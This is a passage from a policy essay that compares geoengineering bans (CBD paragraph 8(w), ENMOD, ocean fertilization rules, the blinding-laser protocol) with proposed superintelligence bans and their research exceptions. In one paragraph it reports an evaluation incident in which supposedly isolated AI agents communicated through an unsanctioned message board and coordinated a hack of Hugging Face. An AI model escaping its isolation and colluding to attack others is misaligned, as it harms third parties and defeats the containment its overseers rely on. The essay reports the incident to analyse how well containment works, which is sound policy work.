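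Case-by-case assessment lets scientists run studies at sea, but approval can depend on which ship and port they use. According to *Next steps for assessing ocean iron fertilization for marine carbon dioxide removal* (Buesseler and colleagues, 2024), the country where the ship is registered or loaded regulates the study. The Environmental Protection Agency does this for American ships and ports, and its permit process for such work is still changing. A team that expected a refusal could look for a ship and a port in a less demanding country.

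Scientists have to guess how a court would apply Florida's law to their work, but under MIRI's draft they could ask the technical body's research division before they started.

### When the evidence has to come from the banned activity

Paragraph 8(w) of the Convention on Biological Diversity's 2010 decision applies until there is "an adequate scientific basis" for geoengineering. In its statement, the Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably. Lifting either ban would depend partly on scientific knowledge, but both bans restrict work that might produce that knowledge.

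Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected in Liron Shapira's debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025) that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating. He said somebody has to "actually build the thing to some extent" and test it in a constrained setting. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do that, and Ball thought such a monopoly might be dangerous too.

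Requiring evidence before a ban can be lifted is circular if the banned activity is the only possible source of that evidence. Drafters can avoid this by allowing enough research to produce the evidence, or by accepting evidence from other sources, such as computer models or weaker versions of the technology.

Paragraph 8(w) allows small outdoor studies and does not restrict computer models or the study of volcanoes, so scientists can learn a good deal about how particles form and spread. They cannot directly test predictions about regional rainfall this way, which is why some researchers think the condition for lifting the ban can never be met safely.

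Ocean fertilization, which the companion to paragraph 8(w) leaves under the Bonn decision, is a clearer case of circularity. Earlier experiments fertilized patches of 25 to 300 square kilometres and followed them for two to six weeks. Buesseler and colleagues explain that plankton in patches this small become diluted, so they clump together less and carry less carbon down. Instruments below a small patch can also miss the carbon as it sinks.

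Buesseler and colleagues propose year-long studies of iron-fertilised ocean patches of 1,000 to 10,000 square kilometres to learn how much carbon stays out of the air for a century. They modelled the largest size with 100 tonnes of iron, several times as much as the boat off Haida Gwaii released. In their model, the extra carbon sinking past 200 metres after 90 days would equal 100,000 to 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

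That is too large to reasonably call "small scale", and the proposed site in the northeast Pacific is far from the coast. The Bonn decision therefore asks governments to prevent the kind of study that could satisfy its own condition. The London framework avoids this problem because it sets no maximum size, but it relies on each government to assess projects honestly.

Nils Gilman's *Hazy Ideas* proposes a moratorium that would bar the deployment of solar geoengineering but encourage research on it. Governments would reconsider deployment only if every condition on a long list were met. For example, average warming would have to exceed a limit of 2 to 2.5 degrees for five to ten years despite the greatest feasible efforts to cut emissions, and an internationally governed research programme would have to be complete.

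Even this design is partly circular. Gilman wants more than 90 per cent confidence in the regional effects, based on models that scientists have checked against observations, but would allow outdoor experiments only if they are too small to alter the climate. Volcanic eruptions could supply some of the observations, but their cooling fades within a few years, while a geoengineering programme might last for generations.

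### Could anyone show that superintelligence is safe?

The statement on superintelligence has no research exception, but it may not need a broad one, because it would prohibit only the development of superintelligence, and scientists could still study weaker systems. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, takes it to mean that nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence, but that ordinary AI development can continue.

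Ball did not see how existing research could proceed in practice. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had opposed superintelligence forever, and that his concern was the "until proven safe" part. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, was surprised because he had assumed this part was a compromise meant to win over people like Ball.

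Evidence from weaker systems can support lifting a ban only if the methods for controlling them also work on stronger ones. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt that include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. But they also expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, where humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, a long record with weaker systems is limited evidence that those problems could be solved.

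The circularity is therefore worst for the people who most fear superintelligence, because the decisive test might cause the disaster they want to prevent. Ball thinks disaster is less likely, so he can more easily accept tests on a partly built system.

Supporters of a ban do not ask for mathematical proof that an AI is safe. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says such a proof is probably impossible even in principle. Tegmark compared the evidence he wants to what governments require for medicines and nuclear reactors.

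The statement would prohibit development, so the comparison with medicines does not fit it well. A drug company develops its product and tests it on volunteers before asking for approval to sell it. Reactors are a closer comparison because, as Tegmark described the rule, a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building.

Engineers can make that calculation because they understand the parts of a reactor. Ball made a similar point about aircraft regulators, who check known properties of a plane's components, such as the chemistry of a turbine, rather than demanding proof that the plane will never crash. AI developers have no comparable understanding of the billions of numbers inside a model. If they gained it, they might be able to judge a design before training it, and the condition would no longer be circular.

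Until then, most of the evidence has to come from tests. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that, unlike ordinary AI research, which shows what a system can do, safety research has to show what nobody can make it do. It argues that a safety claim must survive severe tests, and that the 0.1 per cent of cases that failed are more informative than a score of 99.9 per cent.

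If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a standard statistical rule excludes, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about one in 1,000, and only in situations like those tested. The system must also be built before it can be tested.

### Where research becomes deployment

In solar geoengineering, research and deployment differ mainly in how much material they release. SCoPEx would have released at most two kilograms of dust, less than a billionth of the weight of the sulphur dioxide that Mount Pinatubo emitted. A successful flight would have taught scientists about particles, but cooling the planet would still have required a fleet of aircraft and years of spraying.

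Training a powerful AI model leaves a much smaller gap between research and use. Once training ends, the capability exists in a file that the company can copy and someone else can steal. Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it, and researchers have to run it to study it. Scher and colleagues therefore want to halt development before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control its use as well.

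AI developers can also run limited tests, by trying a method on a small model first or by stopping a large training run partway and examining the result. These tests are the closest equivalents to a small release of particles in geoengineering research and, like such a release, may not reveal how the full version will behave.

A defender of AI research can also argue that the limit should apply to a model's access to the outside world. A company could then train a powerful model as long as it tested the model on isolated computers and released it only if it passed. Ball's constrained setting would provide this isolation, which would serve much the same purpose as the "controlled setting" in paragraph 8(w). Ball also suspected that none of the leading companies would release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the US government.

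An incident during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 weakened that argument. AI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through an unsanctioned message board and coordinated a days-long hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A contractor from the safety group Redwood Research took part in the investigation, and Redwood reports that the investigators took no payment from OpenAI.

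The evaluation was a test, not a product release, yet it led to an attack on another company. If a rule exempted isolated tests, somebody, preferably an outsider, would therefore need to check the isolation before each test. A laboratory could use stronger barriers, so the incident does not show that isolation is impossible, but a more capable system would probably also be better at finding gaps in them. If the equipment in a balloon experiment fails, a few kilograms of dust may escape, whereas an AI system can exploit a fault in its isolation to reach somebody else's property.

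### What AI researchers could still do

The draft by Scher and colleagues would not restrict research on specific applications. The technical body would classify each kind of restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue under monitoring. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research, or supply chips for it. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

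Governments would also have to provide secure ways to report and contain restricted discoveries that researchers make by accident. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear secrecy as a precedent. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private scientist works it out independently. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech, and the government dropped a 1979 case that might have led to a ruling.

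The alternative treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts more research. It covers any improvement to training methods that makes frontier models more capable or efficient, as well as research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. It also explicitly allows for safety work. Its council could authorise safety evaluations by a two-thirds vote, even ones that needed training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Members could also contribute voluntarily to research on alignment and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

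Under either draft, officials would have to distinguish safety research from research that adds capability. Making a model follow instructions more reliably is alignment work, but it also makes the model more useful. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that some alignment techniques could increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a model that reliably follows its user's instructions may also follow a malicious user's. It recommends that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of whether their methods could help malicious users.

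Supporters of rapid development argue that safety research depends on frontier progress because researchers need advanced systems to study. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that a race gives researchers less time with each system. If companies replaced their models every six months instead of every year, researchers would have half as long to use each generation for safety work. Competition would also draw people from safety to capability work.

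This is a good argument for slowing down, but not necessarily for stopping. Under a complete halt, researchers could study existing models indefinitely but would have no access to more capable ones. Scher and colleagues accept that limitation. They also doubt that AI could soon do alignment research, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem and building more capable ones would add to the danger.

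### Did the bans discourage research they allowed?

Ocean fertilization offers the best evidence, because scientists were running experiments regularly before the first restrictions. After LOHAFEX in 2009, the only large experiment was the commercial release off Haida Gwaii, according to the news digest carbondioxide-removal.eu. Ken Buesseler said in Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Newly Published Article Outlines Case for Considering Adding Iron to the Ocean* (2024) that marine scientists had not united behind a specific plan for iron research in over a decade. Researchers were still arguing for new trials in February 2026, according to the institution's *Scientists outline case for next-generation ocean iron fertilization field trials*.

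The experiments stopped soon after the Bonn decision, although the London framework has offered a way to approve them since 2010. If the restrictions caused the pause, they probably did so by making the work controversial and hard to fund. Opponents attribute it to poor results. Geoengineering Monitor's *Ocean Fertilisation* counts at least 16 open-ocean experiments and says all of them failed to prove that the method removes carbon effectively. That would be a reason to lose interest, but Buesseler and colleagues say the earlier studies were not designed to measure how long the carbon stays down. Both explanations are plausible, and the timing alone is not enough to choose between them.

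Politics has more clearly affected where scientists want to work. Buesseler and colleagues think the Southern Ocean has the greatest potential for carbon removal but also the greatest political constraints. They propose starting in the northeast Pacific, which also has calmer currents and good records of past conditions.

The record for solar geoengineering is also mixed. Opposition stopped SPICE and SCoPEx, although paragraph 8(w) arguably allowed both. The CBD decision was at most one of several reasons they stopped. The University of Houston Law Center found that American state bans had undermined legitimate research. This is more direct evidence that bans can impede research, but those bans have no research exception.

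### Did permitted research lead towards deployment?

Many opponents of research exceptions worry that permitted research will lead to a technology's use. Some researchers do plan for this. Buesseler and colleagues want to develop open protocols for full-scale ocean fertilization, which they say may speed up its use if the method proves responsible. The second phase of their plan emphasises the transition to larger deployment. But they also call selling carbon credits premature and want to set limits on ecological change beyond which an experiment would stop.

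Research on ocean fertilization has so far both encouraged and discouraged its use. Companies such as Planktos took up an idea that scientists had been testing, but the LOHAFEX experiment produced evidence against fertilizing much of the Southern Ocean, and no large industry has followed. Solar geoengineering research has not led to deployment either, but so few outdoor experiments have taken place that this is weak evidence about what a larger research programme would lead to.

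The worry is better founded for AI. Companies do much of the most advanced research to sell the results, and a model they train for study can become a product with little further work. Safety methods can become part of products too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed this method partly for alignment, and it became a standard step in making commercial chatbots.

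A research exception for powerful AI would have to regulate what happens to a model after the experiment, including who may keep a copy and whether anyone may sell access to it. The closest environmental equivalent is the Bonn decision's rule against selling carbon offsets from an experiment.

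## Did the bans restrain anyone, and would AI be different?

No state is known to have used the weather as a weapon on a large scale since ENMOD opened for signature in 1977, and none has deployed solar geoengineering. The bans may explain this, but states would have behaved the same way if the technologies did not work, cost too much or interested nobody.

The most convincing evidence for separating these explanations would be a state or company that stopped doing the banned thing because of the ban. Other useful evidence would be a government that had the means and a reason to act but held back, or records of officials citing the ban when they turned a project down. If a ban works by binding its members, they should also behave differently from states outside it.

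*Designing a scenario of unilateral climate intervention*, a preprint, helps in assessing the second kind of evidence. It considers which states might start spraying the stratosphere without broad international consent. Such a state would need the capacity, a motive to change its climate, confidence that the programme would last and work, and some indifference to global condemnation. A ban mainly affects the last of these, so a state's restraint is not evidence that the ban worked if the state had no suitable aircraft or no wish to cool the climate.

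### Weather as a weapon

There is little evidence of this kind that ENMOD restrained anyone. The United States stopped seeding clouds over Southeast Asia five years before it signed, and even then it wanted to keep the option of rainmaking. The Pentagon's low opinion of its own techniques in 1974 is fairly credible, because it had no obvious reason to play down an option it wanted to keep.

States outside ENMOD do not seem to have behaved differently from its parties. France and Israel never joined, and neither is known to have used rain or storms as a weapon. If Russia, which is a party, destroyed the Kakhovka Dam in 2023 to flood the land below, which it denies, then it ignored the treaty when it had an effective technique and a reason to use it. This is one disputed case, but it fits the suspicion that states have complied with ENMOD most reliably when they did not have the weapons it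 bans.

Military interest may be returning. *Weather sovereignty* (Kelkar, 2026) reports that the United States and China have begun to treat atmospheric modification as a matter of national security. If either country found a reliable technique, ENMOD would face a much harder test than any so far.

### The price of cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering is a more puzzling case because some estimates put its benefits far above its costs. Jeffrey Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) studies it as an example of a valuable technology that nobody has pursued. Heninger puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone might gain about $10 billion a year after costs.

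Heninger gives law little weight in explaining why geoengineering has not been deployed. Large countries will not act without outdoor experiments to measure the risks, and those experiments do not happen because most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, funding agencies listen to them, and campaigners block individual projects. Heninger adds that large countries often pursue their own interests when international law is uncertain.

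A taboo among scientists seems to have held back geoengineering research more effectively than the CBD's decisions did. No ban existed before 2006, but the taboo kept the number of papers to one or two a year. After the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke it in 2006, the number grew to more than 50 a year by 2009.

The estimated benefits depend on Heninger's judgment, which many scientists dispute, that geoengineering is much less risky than continued warming. The costs are uncertain too. Physics World's *Could an anti-global warming atmospheric spraying program really work?* reports an estimate of $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year, but only for a programme's first 15 years. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) gives tens of billions of dollars a year for a programme that would cool the Earth by 1 degree by 2050. Solid particles, the kind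 Stardust is developing, could cost far more, since The Debrief reports that they might require ten times as many flights.

There are obstacles besides money. Horton and colleagues calculate that their programme would need one to ten million tonnes of sulphur a year and a fleet of just under a hundred to several hundred aircraft. These would have to carry heavy loads into the stratosphere, and no such aircraft exist. Ten states have the industry to build them: the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, Canada, India and Brazil. The operator would also need airfields in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres.

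They think only two of the ten, the United States and China, could carry on against strong opposition. India, for example, exports medicines to much of the world but imports many of the ingredients from China, which could cut off the supply. A billionaire would do no better, because the companies that could build the aircraft depend on their governments and would not defy them.

It is therefore hard to credit paragraph 8(w) with preventing deployment. Nobody since 2010 has had the aircraft to cool the planet by a degree. A government could have ordered them, but none seems to have done so, not even the United States, which is not a party to the CBD. Horton and colleagues also found that neither the US nor the Chinese government had an official position on solar geoengineering and that policymakers in both countries seemed barely aware of it, so the ban can hardly have restrained them.

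Experts disagree about whether this restraint will last. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, Harvard, November 2026) reports that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. But HeraldNet reports that more than half of the researchers in a New Scientist poll expected a company, billionaire or state acting alone to drive deployment. *A Planetary Cooling Hose* (2025), which revives the idea behind Britain's SPICE project, argues that a huge number of countries and organisations could afford the some tens of millions of dollars needed to design and prototype a stratospheric hose. It concedes that almost none of the groups able to attempt geoengineering will try.

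Martin and Moore think states have strong incentives to act alone. They describe a "free driver" problem, in which one state pays little, gets the cooling at once and spreads most of the harm over everybody else. Horton's *Unilateral Deployment*, published by SRM360, answers that this ignores how other states would react. Sanctions or even military strikes would hit the deploying state immediately, while the benefits would take years to appear and would be shared by the whole world.

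Horton's reply is convincing for a large programme that has to run for decades, but weaker for a small start. Horton and colleagues accept that all ten states could begin spraying on a scale that might not alarm the two superpowers, and that this could change the politics from then on. Governments may also want the technology for reasons other than climate. Horton (2026), in *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics*, suggests that a conspicuous programme few other countries could match would signal a country's power.

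The clearest effects of the CBD's decisions are much smaller. Mexico cited the 2010 moratorium when it announced its own ban in 2023, and Make Sunsets, a tiny company, then moved its balloon launches to the United States. The moratorium probably contributed to that move. Ocean fertilization experiments nearly stopped after 2009, which may be a larger effect, but the cause is disputed, and Planktos had given up before the Bonn decision.

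### When states gave up something that worked

The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water provides stronger evidence of restraint, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all been testing in the atmosphere and stopped. France and China refused to join and kept testing. But France announced in 1974 that it would move its tests underground, after years of protest and after Australia and New Zealand had sued it at the International Court of Justice. China followed in 1980.

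France and China gave up one way of testing, which Horton and colleagues attribute to a strong international norm and American technical help in testing underground. That help matters to the comparison because both countries kept their weapons programmes. The treaty's founders also had a selfish reason to support it, since they already knew how to test underground and hoped to keep other states from acquiring the bomb.

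The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a closer parallel to a preemptive ban, since it forbade a weapon just before armies fielded it. According to Stop Killer Robots (2014), a campaign for a similar ban on autonomous weapons, Sweden and Switzerland called for a ban on blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991.

By 1995 blinding lasers already existed. Human Rights Watch (1995) identified ten American programmes for tactical lasers, at least five of which had produced prototypes. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on them. One of the lasers was mounted on a rifle and could burn out a person's retinas from up to 3,000 feet, according to an Army legal review cited in Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. On 31 August the US government approved a contract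 for 50 prototypes of this weapon. At an arms fair in the Philippines, the Chinese state company Norinco had already advertised a laser as a way to injure people's eyes.

A conference in Vienna adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995, six weeks after the American contract. The United States had opposed the idea in May, but the Pentagon changed its policy in September and cancelled the rifle-mounted laser that autumn. ENMOD has no similar evidence of a government giving up a working weapon that it already had a contract to produce.

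It gave up little else. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids using lasers "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye, or transferring them to anyone. Armies kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, and the protocol does not cover blinding as a side effect of their legitimate use. States may still develop and stockpile the forbidden weapons. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the protocol has no inspections, no duty to disclose existing stocks and no penalties.

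The ban on use seems to have held, because no state is publicly known to have fielded a blinding laser in battle since. But Physics Today's *Laser blinding weapons in Iraq* (2006), a summary of a newspaper report, states that the protocol had not stopped the US military from developing them. American troops in Iraq were then starting to use lasers to dazzle drivers who ignored checkpoints. The protocol permits this because the effect is meant to be temporary.

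Timing probably helped. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the same conference was also supposed to strengthen the rules on landmines but did not finish doing so. Armies already relied on their millions of landmines, but none yet relied on blinding lasers. It also helped that the idea of blinding people horrified many, and that soldiers forbidden to blind an enemy could still use their guns.

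### Where AI differs

| | Solar geoengineering | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Private profit | Little, unless governments become customers | Large, from products already on sale |
| Military value | Doubtful | High, in intelligence, cyberattacks and weapons |
| Capable actors | Ten states, only two of them against strong opposition | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Speed | Years to design and build the aircraft | New models every few months |
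| Visibility of a violation | Aircraft in constant flight, and particles that others can sample | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |
| When harm can begin | After large-scale release | Possibly during training or testing |

Most of these differences make AI harder to ban. Stardust and its investors are counting on government contracts, according to Politico's *Betting on climate failure, these investors could earn billions*, so governments could ruin the business by not buying. AI companies sell to businesses and the public, and they depend much less on government orders than aircraft manufacturers do. A ban would take away income they already expect, so they would lobby against it.

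Armies could give up blinding lasers because the weapon was separate from their other uses of lasers. Superintelligence is much harder to separate from the AI that armed forces want. The chips and training methods that produce better tools for finding weaknesses in enemy software also bring developers closer to a system nobody can control. A defence ministry might sincerely oppose building such a system and still refuse to give up the tools.

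Violations of an AI ban would also be harder to detect. Many countries could detect nuclear tests by sampling the air, and Yahav and colleagues want to tag stratospheric particles so that states can trace who released them. A trained AI model leaves no such airborne evidence. Large data centres are easy to find, but inspectors would have to get inside to learn what the chips were doing. AI Impacts adds that computer prices are falling faster than aircraft prices, so the number of groups able to break a ban would probably grow faster for AI than for geoengineering.

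The best argument that AI would be easier to ban than geoengineering is that only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips. Sulphur is cheap and available almost everywhere, so nobody could stop geoengineering by controlling it. But the aircraft for geoengineering would also come from a few manufacturers, which narrows the difference. Those aircraft also do not exist yet, whereas companies already own huge numbers of AI chips, so a ban on AI would have to cover the existing stock as well as new production.

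AI also resembles geoengineering in that two governments could probably enforce a ban. If Horton and colleagues are right that the United States and China could together stop any other state from cooling the planet, the two countries could presumably put similar pressure on a state that tried to build superintelligence. They would have to agree first, and mutual suspicion makes that harder for AI than for geoengineering because each side expects a military advantage from AI.

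Self-interest could help restrain states from building dangerous AI. A state that sprays the stratosphere may benefit from the cooling while its neighbour loses the monsoon, whereas a state that built an AI nobody could control would be among the victims. Its leaders would therefore have a reason to hold back even if they cared about no one else. The free-driver problem would largely disappear, but only if leaders believed the danger was real.

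Many people do not take the danger from AI seriously. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) call the claims of an imminent catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks, spurious. They consider the reckless expansion of computing in the race to build AGI a bigger threat. A government that shared their view might limit data centres to protect the climate, but it would have little reason to admit foreign inspectors. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has taken the danger seriously enough to call for companies to "pace the frontier", which would slow development but falls well short of a ban. Leading companies may accept limits more readily if the limits also hold back newcomers, as the nuclear powers did in 1963.

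On balance, AI looks harder to ban than solar geoengineering because there are commercial and military reasons to cheat, and geoengineering has so far given states few of either. Concentrated chip supply makes an AI ban more practical to enforce, but it does not remove those reasons.

It would also again be hard to tell whether a ban had restrained anyone. If governments banned superintelligence and none appeared for ten years, supporters would credit the ban and sceptics would reply that nobody had been close to building it. The effect of a limit on training computation would be easier to see, because companies already exceed the limits in MIRI's draft. If they stopped, outsiders could tell that the rule had changed the companies' behaviour, but not whether it had prevented a disaster.

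### What a weak ban can do

A ban without inspections or penalties can still establish a norm, and a norm can influence states that never accepted the rule, as it did when France and China stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But they were under heavy pressure from neighbours and a superpower, and no government has faced comparable pressure over paragraph 8(w).

A weak ban can also provide a forum. The CBD's regular meetings gave Pacific island states a place to defend the moratorium in 2024, and the London treaties' working groups have since studied techniques that nobody had in mind in 2008. But a forum can easily lapse, as ENMOD's did after its members last met in 1992. A treaty on AI would need meetings at fixed dates, whether or not anyone requested them.

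Officials who doubt a project can cite a ban as a reason to refuse money or permission. This can matter a great deal when public agencies pay for the research, and AI Impacts concludes from the history of geoengineering that preventing research can prevent use. But the effect seems to be fading in geoengineering. Chalmin (2026), writing for a campaign group that opposes the technology, reports in *Geoengineering the stratosphere* that funding for stratospheric research is "increasing massively". The effect would be weaker for AI from the start, because private investors pay for most of the work.

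Governments could strengthen a weak ban without inspections. SRM360 suggests that they announce in advance how they would jointly respond to a state that deployed solar geoengineering alone. The United States, China and their allies could do the same for AI, for example by agreeing to cut off chip sales to anyone caught training above a limit. This would discourage open violations more than secret ones.

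The main danger of a weak ban is that governments treat the subject as closed. In the early 1960s the United States put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to test a way of reflecting radio signals. The Soviet Union objected and threatened to destroy the experiment. The two sides eventually accepted a duty to consult other states before potentially harmful experiments in space, which became part of the Outer Space Treaty. Horton and colleagues report that no state has ever formally invoked it. Ministers who had signed a declaration on human control of AI could likewise cite it whenever somebody asked for inspections.

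This harm is as hard to prove as the bans' success. Without ENMOD, states might have negotiated something stricter or agreed on nothing, since the United States had already rejected a broader ban in 1974. But delay would probably do more harm with AI. After 13 years, the London Protocol's 2013 amendment still lacks enough acceptances to take effect, and this has done little visible damage because few people want to fertilize the sea. If AI training kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then after 13 years, training a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than half an hour on a single H100 chip. The trend may not last that long, but a limit on training compute that took 13 years to take effect would be useless well before then.
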